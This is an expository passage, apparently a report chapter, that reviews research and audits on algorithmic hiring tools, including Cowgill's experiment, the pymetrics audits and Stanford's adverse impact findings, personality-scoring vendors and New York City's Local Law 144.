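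The argument holds only if the exceptions are unrelated to ability and the grading afterwards is fair. If biased interviewers passed only 20% of the obscure graduates, the model would have no evidence in their favor, even if the recruiter had chosen at random. In a separate paper on the theory, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) adds that experts who are too consistent may be a poor source of training data. Cowgill says the gains in the experiment were greatest among applicants whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently. However, the draft's section on the role of noise is blank, so the theory is plausible but less well supported than the experimental result.

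A model that reproduces past hiring decisions almost perfectly probably learned from consistent recruiters and had little chance to improve on their choices, even though it may look accurate. A model can also give a feature negative weight and still help applicants who have it, if recruiters penalized it more. To find out whom a model helps or harms, an auditor has to compare its choices with those the employer would otherwise have made.

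### Trying applicants the model is unsure about

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a model experiments deliberately. They first released the study in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version in 2026. They used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

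Both of their models learned only from people who had been through an interview, so a recruiter's rejection didn't count as a failure. The first was an ordinary supervised model, which ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose two applicants have a predicted chance of 10%. One has a familiar background, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and scores about 14. The other has an unusual background, with an uncertainty of 8 points, and scores about 26. The exploring model selects the second applicant for an interview, and the result makes its later predictions for similar people more certain. The bonus for uncertainty therefore shrinks with experience, and applicants like the second keep getting interviews only if enough of them succeed.

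| Who chose the interviewees | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models chose people whom the company was more likely to hire. The supervised model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The share under the exploring model didn't decline over the 16-month test. Forcing the supervised model to match the makeup of the applicant pool worked much worse, with a hire rate of about 10%.

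The models never ran live, so the hire rates of 32% and 27% are estimates. The company hadn't interviewed most of the applicants the models picked, so Li and colleagues inferred their prospects from similar applicants it had interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something that wasn't in the data. But the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters had little useful information beyond the data.

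A further test showed a much smaller gain. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The models probably chose better than the recruiters, but the evidence that they nearly tripled the hire rate is weaker.

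Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, and the share of Asian interviewees rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so the original model had given a smaller bonus for this more familiar trait. Without that information, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. The hire rate fell only slightly.

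### Must a model trained on biased decisions be biased?

Rambachan and Roth show that whether a model trained on biased decisions reproduces the bias depends on the label it is trained to predict and on whose records are in the training data.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Effect of more bias against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | People the employer hired | The group's scores rise |
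| Whether the employer hired the person | All applicants | The group's scores fall |
| Good performance, counting everyone not hired as a failure | All applicants | The group's scores fall |

A hypothetical example explains the surprising result in the first row. Black and White applicants have identical résumés, and performance in both groups would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A manager who can judge that performance accurately in person hires White applicants above 50 and Black applicants above 70, so the White hires average 75 and the Black hires 85. A model trained only on résumés, race and the performance of those hired will predict 85 for Black applicants and 75 for White ones, although both groups average 50. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

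Bias reversal requires that managers know something useful that isn't in the data, and that the measure of performance is unbiased. The measure will often be biased, since supervisors' ratings can share the bias of the hiring decision. Rambachan and Roth tested their theory in a simulation using data on New York police searches, not hiring. Bias reversal also isn't always good for the employer. According to *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a model trained on the outcomes of accepted applicants serves the firm better when past prejudice was mild, but a model trained to copy past decisions serves it better when that prejudice was severe.

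Cowgill's algorithm used a label of the kind in the third row, yet it helped nontraditional applicants. This is possible because a model can inherit some of the recruiters' bias and still be less biased than they were. In the university example, more bias against graduates of obscure universities lowers their offer rate in the records, but the model still ranks them first until the recruiter picks them less than 25% of the time.

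The supervised model in *Hiring as Exploration* looks closer to the first row because it was trained only on people the company had interviewed. But its label was another company decision rather than job performance, and the recruiters seemed to have no useful private information. There was therefore little reason to expect bias reversal, and the model selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters had.

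The common claim is true of models that copy the decisions of consistently biased recruiters, but not of all models trained on past hiring decisions. An auditor can't apply it without knowing what the model was trained to predict, what sample it was trained on, and how consistent the recruiters were.

### Interviews and offers are proxies too

Both studies judged their models mainly by interviews, offers and hires, which are proxies for performance. At the company Cowgill studied, most interviews were unstructured, with interviewers choosing their own questions. In Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, unstructured interviews have an average validity of only 0.19. An algorithm that accurately predicts who will pass them could be predicting interviewers' tastes rather than job performance.

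Cowgill therefore also looked at the engineers' work. The algorithm's additional hires added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day than the recruiters' choices. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may need fewer. But the company reviewed all code for quality and didn't reward volume, and the interviewers who had approved these hires had no control over the count.

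An applicant is hired only if they receive an offer and accept it, so a model that predicts hiring can raise its success rate by choosing people with few other options. Li and colleagues checked for this by training models on offers instead, and found similar effects on success rates and diversity.

The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, too few to train a reliable model. Among the 180 employees they could test, scores from the models trained on hires had no statistically significant relationship with top performance ratings. Scores from the models trained on offers had a significant relationship with top ratings but didn't predict promotion. The applicants recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to earn a top rating.

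## Personality scores read from video and résumés

Developers who distrust past hiring decisions can train a model to score personality instead, and several vendors have done so. Their tools score traits such as extraversion or dependability from a recorded interview, a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. An employer who hires on these scores could be wrong to assume that they measure the traits or that the traits matter in the job.

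### What these models learn to reproduce

Nobody can observe a personality trait directly, so the training label is usually someone's opinion of it. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models on two common kinds of label. They collected 1,073 usable mock interviews from online workers and students, most of whom also answered a questionnaire about their own personality. Student raters with an hour or two of training watched the videos and scored everyone on the Big Five, the traits personality researchers use most (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The models used people's words, voices and facial movements to predict either the questionnaire answers or the raters' scores, neither of which measures job performance.

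Commercial vendors can be much less open. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from text. Neither company publishes its training data. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy, based partly on users' ratings of the profiles, which show only that the profiles looked right to them. Both tools score people on DiSC, which has four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). The DiSC website recommends against using the scores to screen applicants.

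Humantic AI also ranks applicants by how closely they match an "ideal candidate", whom the employer can specify with a LinkedIn address. If the employer picks a star employee, the tool scores applicants on how closely they match that one person's inferred personality.

### An outside audit of two personality tools

Rhea and colleagues bought ordinary subscriptions to both tools for about $3,000 and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021. They used résumés, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter accounts from 94 people with an average age of 26. For each test they changed one thing that shouldn't affect anyone's personality, scored everybody again and correlated the two sets of scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 for every trait, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

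| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé 31 days later | Identical scores | 0.96 or higher |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

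Each range runs from the least stable trait to the most stable. Humantic AI's figures in the third row come from the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. A group this small can't give precise correlations, but chance wouldn't bring a true correlation of 0.90 close to zero.

Humantic AI's handling of LinkedIn addresses explains the second row. When a résumé contained one, the tool appeared to ignore the résumé and score the LinkedIn profile. It also stored the email address that had appeared with each profile. When the researchers uploaded a page that was blank except for such an email address, the tool returned the personality scores of the associated profile. In one case, it had matched a participant's profile to the email address of someone listed as a reference.

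The researchers scored the two versions of the résumé about four months apart, so time could account for some of the difference. But scores for an identical résumé barely changed over a month, so time alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.08. A bigger limitation is that they tested the trait scores, not the match scores that employers may use to rank people. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined to stay independent, giving up possible access to the model and its data.

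### Why an unreliable score can't be valid

Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool is a valid test, because a score has to be reliable before it can be valid. To see why, treat every score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Random errors in a personality score have nothing to do with random errors in a performance rating, so only the true values can make the two correlate. The errors still widen the spread of both measures, and this dilutes the correlation:

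observed validity = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. (The correction for unreliable supervisors' ratings uses the same formula in reverse.)

Crystal's dominance scores from the same people's résumés and LinkedIn profiles correlated at only 0.23. If that is the score's reliability, and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, then the score's correlation with those ratings (its validity) can be at most √(0.23 × 0.60) = 0.37, and it would reach that only if dominance completely determined performance. If the true correlation between dominance and performance were 0.3, the score's validity would be 0.11, compared with 0.22 for a test with a reliability of 0.90.

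By this formula, the file-format result is much less damaging, because a reliability of 0.82 allows a validity of up to 0.70, well above what any selection method achieves. The result matters more to individual applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, changing the file format would move about one applicant in five from one half of the ranking to the other.

Crystal gave identical scores to identical text, so its résumé scores could in principle predict performance even if its LinkedIn scores didn't. But two scores that barely correlate can't both be good measures of the same trait. The low ceiling on validity therefore applies when employers compare applicants scored from different sources, which the vendors let them do.

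### Glasses and bookshelves

Scoring someone twice reveals only errors that change between the two occasions. If a video model marks people down for wearing glasses, an applicant who always wears them will lose points both times, and the tool will look reliable. Finding this kind of error requires a paired test, such as scoring the same applicant with and without glasses.

Journalists at the Bavarian broadcaster BR ran such tests in 2021 on a video tool from Retorio, a Munich startup. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, wearing glasses changed the personality assessment, and a bookshelf in the background helped applicants. The results are good evidence that the model responded to things other than personality, but they can't show how much such features matter across thousands of real applicants, whose videos differ in many ways at once.

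Such a preference may come from the training label, as with models trained on recruiters' decisions. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned stereotypes about appearance from the raters.

### How well video scores match human judgments

Hickman and colleagues tested each model on people who had answered different interview questions from those in its training data. This is a realistic test, since some vendors let clients write their own questions. Models trained on raters' judgments produced scores that correlated at 0.37 on average with raters' judgments of the new people. For models trained on questionnaire answers, the correlation with the new people's answers was only 0.07, so these models would be almost useless as a substitute for a personality questionnaire.

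The correlation averaged 0.37 but varied widely between traits. For extraversion it was 0.64, higher than the agreement the researchers expected from a single human rater. The extraversion models gave higher scores for long answers, loud and fast speech, and smiling, all of which are easy to detect. The models were much worse at scoring emotional stability, which is harder to see.

The team also interviewed 99 students twice with the same questions, about two weeks apart on average. Scores from the models trained on raters' judgments correlated at 0.50 between the two interviews, ranging from 0.23 for emotional stability to 0.70 for extraversion. The models trained on questionnaire answers scored emotional stability much more consistently, with a correlation of 0.76. Yet in new samples, those scores correlated at only 0.10 with people's own answers about emotional stability, so the models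 were measuring something fairly consistently, but it was hardly emotional stability.

This study had no measure of job performance, so the researchers used school and college results. The models' scores had some small correlations with high school grades and admissions tests, but none of their correlations with college grades was statistically significant. Conscientiousness is the most interesting trait because it predicts performance in many kinds of job. Raters' judgments of it correlated with college grades at 0.15 and 0.19 in the two student samples. The models' conscientiousness scores had correlations of -0.05 to 0.11 with college grades, but 0.09 to 0.22 with the ACT, a college admissions test.

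All three conscientiousness models gave higher scores for long answers and long words, and lower scores for words like "yes" and "OK". They may have picked up verbal skill, which raters can mistake for diligence, and missed whatever the raters noticed that was associated with good grades. The correlations are too small to settle this, but an auditor could check a commercial tool in the same way, by testing whether its "conscientiousness" score correlates more strongly with vocabulary than with reliable work.

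### HireVue's audit and its withdrawal of facial analysis

HireVue, a large vendor of automated video interviews, used to analyze applicants' faces as well as their speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. It also accused the company of deceptively claiming that it did not use facial recognition (EPIC, 2021).

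HireVue announced on January 12, 2021, about a year after the complaint, that it was giving up visual analysis. It had already stopped using it in March 2020, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). The company explained in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant predictive power. Its research had found that, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did.

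The explanation is plausible. In the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on raters' judgments, facial movements and head position accounted for only about 9% of the weight for conscientiousness, and words accounted for more than 80% for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. But the explanation also means that an employer could have dropped facial analysis with little loss of accuracy, and so avoided its risks for people whose disabilities affect their expressions.

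In the same announcement, HireVue released the results of an audit it had commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). The auditors examined one ready-made assessment that the company considered representative. It was for early-career candidates, including students recruited on campus. Zuloaga quotes their conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", which refers to the company's assessments in general, not just the one audited.

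Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, praised HireVue as one of the first companies to commission an outside audit of algorithmic bias and thought others should follow. But a critic whose essay Low (2021) reposted argued that HireVue seemed to want good press more than real scrutiny. The critic noted that an audited company can withhold its data and models, or make the audit more meaningful by widening it.

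An outside audit was better than none, and fairness was reasonable to examine. But the conclusion HireVue publicized was about fairness and bias, while EPIC had also questioned whether the tools could measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" at all. Checking that would have required evidence about what the scores measured and how well high scorers did their jobs.

### The best evidence for automated interviews

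HireVue researchers Liff, Mondragon and colleagues later published such evidence in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Their models use only the interview transcript. They score 15 competencies, such as problem solving and dependability, and learned from ratings of real applicants' answers. The 30 raters had more thorough training than those in the study by Hickman and colleagues, and used scales that describe weak, middling and strong answers.

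The results were much better than for personality. The models' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.66 on average. The raters' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.66, so even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.81. When applicants interviewed again, an average of 44 days later, their two scores correlated at 0.72.

Liff and colleagues compared scores with job performance in five organizations, with 1,124 people in total. The uncorrected correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24, compared with an uncorrected average of 0.32 for structured interviews with human raters. If the performance measures had a reliability of 0.60, the corrected average would be about 0.31, the same as the revised estimate for mental ability tests. One of the organizations, a call center, measured performance with customer satisfaction surveys, so a bias shared by supervisors and raters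 can't explain the result there.

This is the strongest evidence for automated interviews, and it makes them hard to dismiss outright. But it comes from only five samples, and four of the five researchers worked for HireVue. HireVue advertises correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 with job-related outcomes. The higher figures may come from other studies or from statistical corrections, so buyers should ask how they were obtained.

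The study also found small differences between demographic groups, partly because the developers had penalized models that produced large ones. But for the main sample, they had to use software to guess applicants' race, sex and age from video stills, and it was right about race 87% of the time. Misclassifying applicants tends to make group differences look smaller than they are.

The 15 scores may not measure 15 different things. The communication score had an average correlation of 0.74 with the scores for other competencies, which was higher than its correlation with the raters' judgments of communication. The raters had scored communication together with the other competency in each answer, which may have blurred the two. An employer who selects for "dependability" may therefore partly be selecting people who speak well. That could be useful in a call center, but an employer hiring for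 work that involves less talking would need to check whether speaking well predicts performance.

These studies leave open questions about newer tools. *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examines models that score cognitive ability from video. Group differences are a particular concern for these models because cognitive ability tests show such large ones. Lau (2026) describes automated interviewers with human-like faces and voices that use language models to respond to each applicant in real time. If their follow-up questions vary between applicants, the interviews become less structured, and validity figures from interviews with fixed questions may not apply.

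## pymetrics: one vendor examined twice

Tools that score personality from video or résumés usually learn from someone's opinion of a person's traits. pymetrics instead recorded how applicants played short games and compared them with a client's own staff. It twice gave outside researchers unusual access. In 2020, a Northeastern University team inspected its source code and concluded that pymetrics passed the audit. In May 2026, a Stanford-led team analyzed its recommendations and found adverse impact against Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions they could test. Both findings can be right, because the first team checked how pymetrics tested its models before release, while the second examined the models' recommendations for real applicants.

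### What the models learned to find

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes how pymetrics built each client's model. A pymetrics analyst asked the client how it judged performance in the role. The client supplied performance data, and 50 to 100 of its high performers played the games. pymetrics compared these employees with a sample from its database that was meant to approximate likely applicants. The 12 core games produced 64 measurements per player, and pymetrics used a standard classification method to look for the combination that best separated the two groups.

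The model couldn't learn what separates good employees from bad ones because the sample didn't consist of poor performers in the same role. Suppose 80% of a bank's best analysts make quick decisions in the games, compared with 50% of people in the database. The model will then score quick applicants higher. But if 80% of the bank's worst analysts are also quick, perhaps because the bank hired all its analysts with a timed test, speed is unrelated to performance among them.

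pymetrics was open about the target, which makes it a declared proxy. It also required a minimum level of accuracy from every model. With this training data, however, accuracy means how well the model separates a client's top staff from other people. A model could do that almost perfectly and still have a validity coefficient near zero among the people who apply.

### The test before release

Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 players from its database who had reported their sex and race, with each demographic group equally represented. The company searched for the set of game measurements that predicted best while keeping the lowest impact ratio above 0.8. It then checked the final model at two common cutoffs for recommending candidates, the top 50% and the top 30% of scorers.

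If the most accurate model failed, pymetrics could use a less accurate one that passed. If none passed, it worked with the client to choose different employees as examples, or abandoned the model.

### The 2020 audit

Northeastern's auditors worked in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave them eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed projects. pymetrics picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months. It included a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test, and it supplied the seventh with its full data. The auditors asked five questions.

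| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as inputs? | No, and they don't use obvious stand-ins such as zip codes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by manipulating its data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could an employee of pymetrics release an untested model? | The software allows it, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist's review make it unlikely |
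| Does the way pymetrics prepares data distort the test? | Not enough to change the result |

The most impressive part of the audit is the attempt to cheat the system. The auditors considered clients who supplied staff from only one demographic group, or who had one employee play the games 50 times under different names. Whatever data the auditors fed in, the code either found a model that passed when tested on the bias group or stopped.

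The auditors also checked whether data preparation could hide differences between groups. When players skip a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median result for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so filling gaps with a common value could make the groups look more alike than they are. They filled the gaps in several other ways and retested one model, which still passed at cutoffs as strict as accepting only the top 20%. A more selective employer would have had less assurance, since impact ratios tend to fall as cutoffs rise.

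Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the audit's limits.

### What the auditors agreed not to examine

The audit's limits were large. The auditors did not examine whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter in a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They had also agreed in advance not to question pymetrics's use of the four-fifths rule or its choice of groups, and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They looked only at tests before release, not at results for real applicants.

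pymetrics paid for the audit, which raises an obvious conflict of interest. The auditors took the money as a grant to their university, and received all of it before they delivered any findings. They published the contract and budget, kept their test methods secret from the company and retained the right to publish bad results. Four pymetrics employees were co-authors of the 2021 paper, but it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. At pymetrics's request, the auditors removed the section on model training from the public version of their report.

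The safeguards make the findings credible, and the audit's narrow scope is a bigger problem than the payment. The auditors did not test whether the product selects good workers or treats applicants fairly, but an employer could easily take "passed" to mean that it does both.

Wilson and colleagues identified a weakness in the bias group that turned out to matter. Its members had applied to pymetrics's earlier clients and chosen to report their sex and race, so they may differ from the applicants for a particular job. The auditors found this tolerable partly because pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the retests.

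### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues had records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Under their agreement with pymetrics, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block its publication.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A 2023 paper by pymetrics's own researchers had also found no adverse impact, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, it reported only aggregate results. Sarah Bana, a member of the Stanford-led team, pointed out in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the 2023 paper also covered far fewer positions.

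The team then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines require, and counted adverse impact only where a ratio below 0.8 was also statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
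| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column uses the corrected counts. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favored group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

Some accounts misreport these figures. The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough applicants who reported their race, but *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives it as a share of all jobs in the data. The share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact against them is 30.70%. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications.

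### The significance test

The test for a single position compares the selection rate of the most favored group, s₁, with that of another group, s₂:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined.

A position with the average number of applications (2,404) and the overall racial mix of the data would have about 342 White and 86 Black applicants who reported their race. Suppose the model recommends 60% of the White applicants and 47% of the Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.78. The combined recommendation rate is 0.574, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 0.060. This gives a z of 2.18, above the required 1.96, so the position counts as having adverse impact.

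But if the groups had the same underlying rate, chance would still produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Testing hundreds of positions would therefore produce many false alarms. To limit these, the team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks positions from the strongest evidence to the weakest and sets a different threshold for each. With 100 positions, the probability of getting such a large difference by chance must be below 0.05% for the first position, 0.1% for the second, and so on up to 5% for the last. The correction keeps the lowest-ranked position that meets its threshold and every position ranked above it. The example position, at 3%, would be kept only if more than half of all positions had similarly strong evidence.

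The correction aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags, or about 4 of the 82. A regulator might be less strict. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EEOC may investigate employers selectively, so the uncorrected counts could matter just as much in practice.

The missing data are a more serious limitation. About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The team left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race, and believes it therefore underestimated total adverse impact. It very likely did undercount the positions and people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the positions with enough data may differ from the rest. Many of these positions may also be outside the United States, in which case the four-fifths rule doesn't apply to them. Only 16% of applicants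 reported living in the United States, and more than half have no country on record.

### How pooling hides a disparity

A hypothetical vendor with two clients shows how a large disparity can disappear.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Warehouse | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.50 for White applicants |
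| Both | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 1.00 |

Each model fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the pooled ratio is perfect. Being recommended for warehouse jobs doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Bana told Smith that this is roughly the pattern in the pymetrics data. But only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so large disparities in opposite directions can't have canceled out very often. Dilution, where many jobs with small disparities mask a few with large ones, probably explains more. Suppose ten jobs each recommend 60% of White applicants, nine of them recommend 57% of Black applicants, and the tenth recommends 36%. If the jobs have equal numbers of applicants from each group, the pooled ratio is 0.92, even though the ratio at the tenth job is 0.60.

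Smaller pools can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact even after the correction. Pooled calculations are still used, and New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to call for them when a vendor supplies data from several employers.

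### How a model could pass before release and fail afterwards

A model that barely passes on the bias group can fail on applicants who differ only modestly from that group. Suppose the model recommends half of the White players in the bias group at its cutoff, and Black players' scores average 0.2 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, it recommends 42% of the Black players, and the ratio is 0.84. If the gap among applicants for a particular job is 0.3 standard deviations, it recommends 38% of Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.76. The gap could widen just because the employer recruits Black and White applicants in different places.

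The retests on real applicants were supposed to catch this problem. Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that the retests missed some models or caught them only after many people had applied, though the published results don't show whether pymetrics later replaced those models.

The models never received anyone's race, so any disparity must come from how people played. Bana guesses that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. She gives the example of a balloon-popping game meant to measure risk tolerance. Someone close to the poverty line may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for this.

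The 2020 audit offers some indirect support. Wilson and colleagues compared pairs of racial and ethnic groups on each of the 64 game measurements. One statistical test found significant differences in 17.5% of the comparisons, and another in 33.4%. The samples were large, so many of these differences may have been small, but a model that combines dozens of measurements can turn small differences into a larger one.

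The new data also cover the combinations of race and sex that the auditors had agreed not to test. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications, and those with adverse impact against Black men received 35.43% of Black men's. Both percentages are higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants overall, partly because each group is compared with the most favored combination of race and sex, which sets a higher standard.

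### Rejection by every employer

Applying to several companies through pymetrics did not give someone several independent chances, because the companies' models all used the same stored game results. In 42 cases, two companies used the same model, so an applicant to both would get the same score twice. This was rare. More often, different models scored the applicant but gave similar weight to the same behavior.

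Bommasani and colleagues measured how often applicants were recommended for none of the positions they applied to, an outcome they call *systemic rejection*. Among people who applied to four positions, the rate was 10%. The team compared observed rates with a baseline that assumes rejections at different positions are independent. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the chance of four rejections would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The team's baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate instead. Observed rates were significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

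Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected closely matched the baseline. The team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

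This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, even employers who use completely separate and accurate tests will often reject the same people. Real applicants, unlike fictitious ones, also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those who apply to ten positions probably include an unusually large number whom employers keep rejecting.

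A simulation is not affected by who keeps applying. pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 models. The team then looked at positions each person might realistically have applied to, based on where other applicants to the same positions had also applied. A person would have had to apply to 25 of these to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

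The simulation is good evidence that the models' decisions were correlated, but it can't show why. The models might all be able to detect good workers. They might also share an irrelevant preference, since every client's staff played the same core games and pymetrics compared them all with people from the same database. An irrelevant preference shared by a vendor's models can make the same people lose their chance at many employers, while a single recruiter's preference affects applicants to only one.

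### The missing performance data

Neither team could check whether the people pymetrics recommended did their jobs better than the people it didn't. Bommasani and colleagues also didn't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. Their results therefore can't show whether the disparities came from differences that matter at work, or whether another procedure would have served employers equally well with less adverse impact.

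pymetrics was in a better position to find out. It told the 2020 auditors that it studied the job performance of people its clients hired, and showed them a confidential presentation on whether the games were valid. Wilson and colleagues urged the company to publish those results. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the 2026 study, and Marketplace couldn't reach pymetrics either.

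An employer can test the scores itself, without waiting for the vendor. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they do. Suppose an employer does this until it has hired 100 people from the top half of scores and 100 from the bottom half, without using the scores to choose among them. If the validity coefficient is 0.3, the top-half group should perform about half a standard deviation better on average, a gap easy to detect with this many people. Bana recommends repeating the test regularly, because the work is likely to change faster than the algorithm.

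## New York City's bias audit law in practice

Both teams that examined pymetrics had the company's cooperation. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to get independent bias audits, and it was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Few employers have published an audit since then, and the audits compare selection rates by sex and race but don't test whether a tool predicts job performance.

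### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to automated employment decision tools, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. The software must produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights. A model trained on past hires meets the second condition, but a rule written by a person, such as one that rejects anyone with a six-month gap in employment, does not. The simple filters that Fuller and colleagues found at many employers therefore need no audit.

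For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule conclusions from other sources, including people's judgment.

Suppose a bank chooses interviewees by giving a model's score a weight of 40%, and a recruiter's opinion and a writing test 30% each. The bank needs an audit because the score has the most weight. If the bank weighted all three equally, it wouldn't need one, even though the model would be the same and most of the same people would get interviews.

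Probably few employers write down such weights, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Few hiring managers say they let AI decide with limited human review, so most employers can plausibly claim that the law does not cover them. Yet AI recommendations can sway the people who review them, as they did in Cowgill's experiment.

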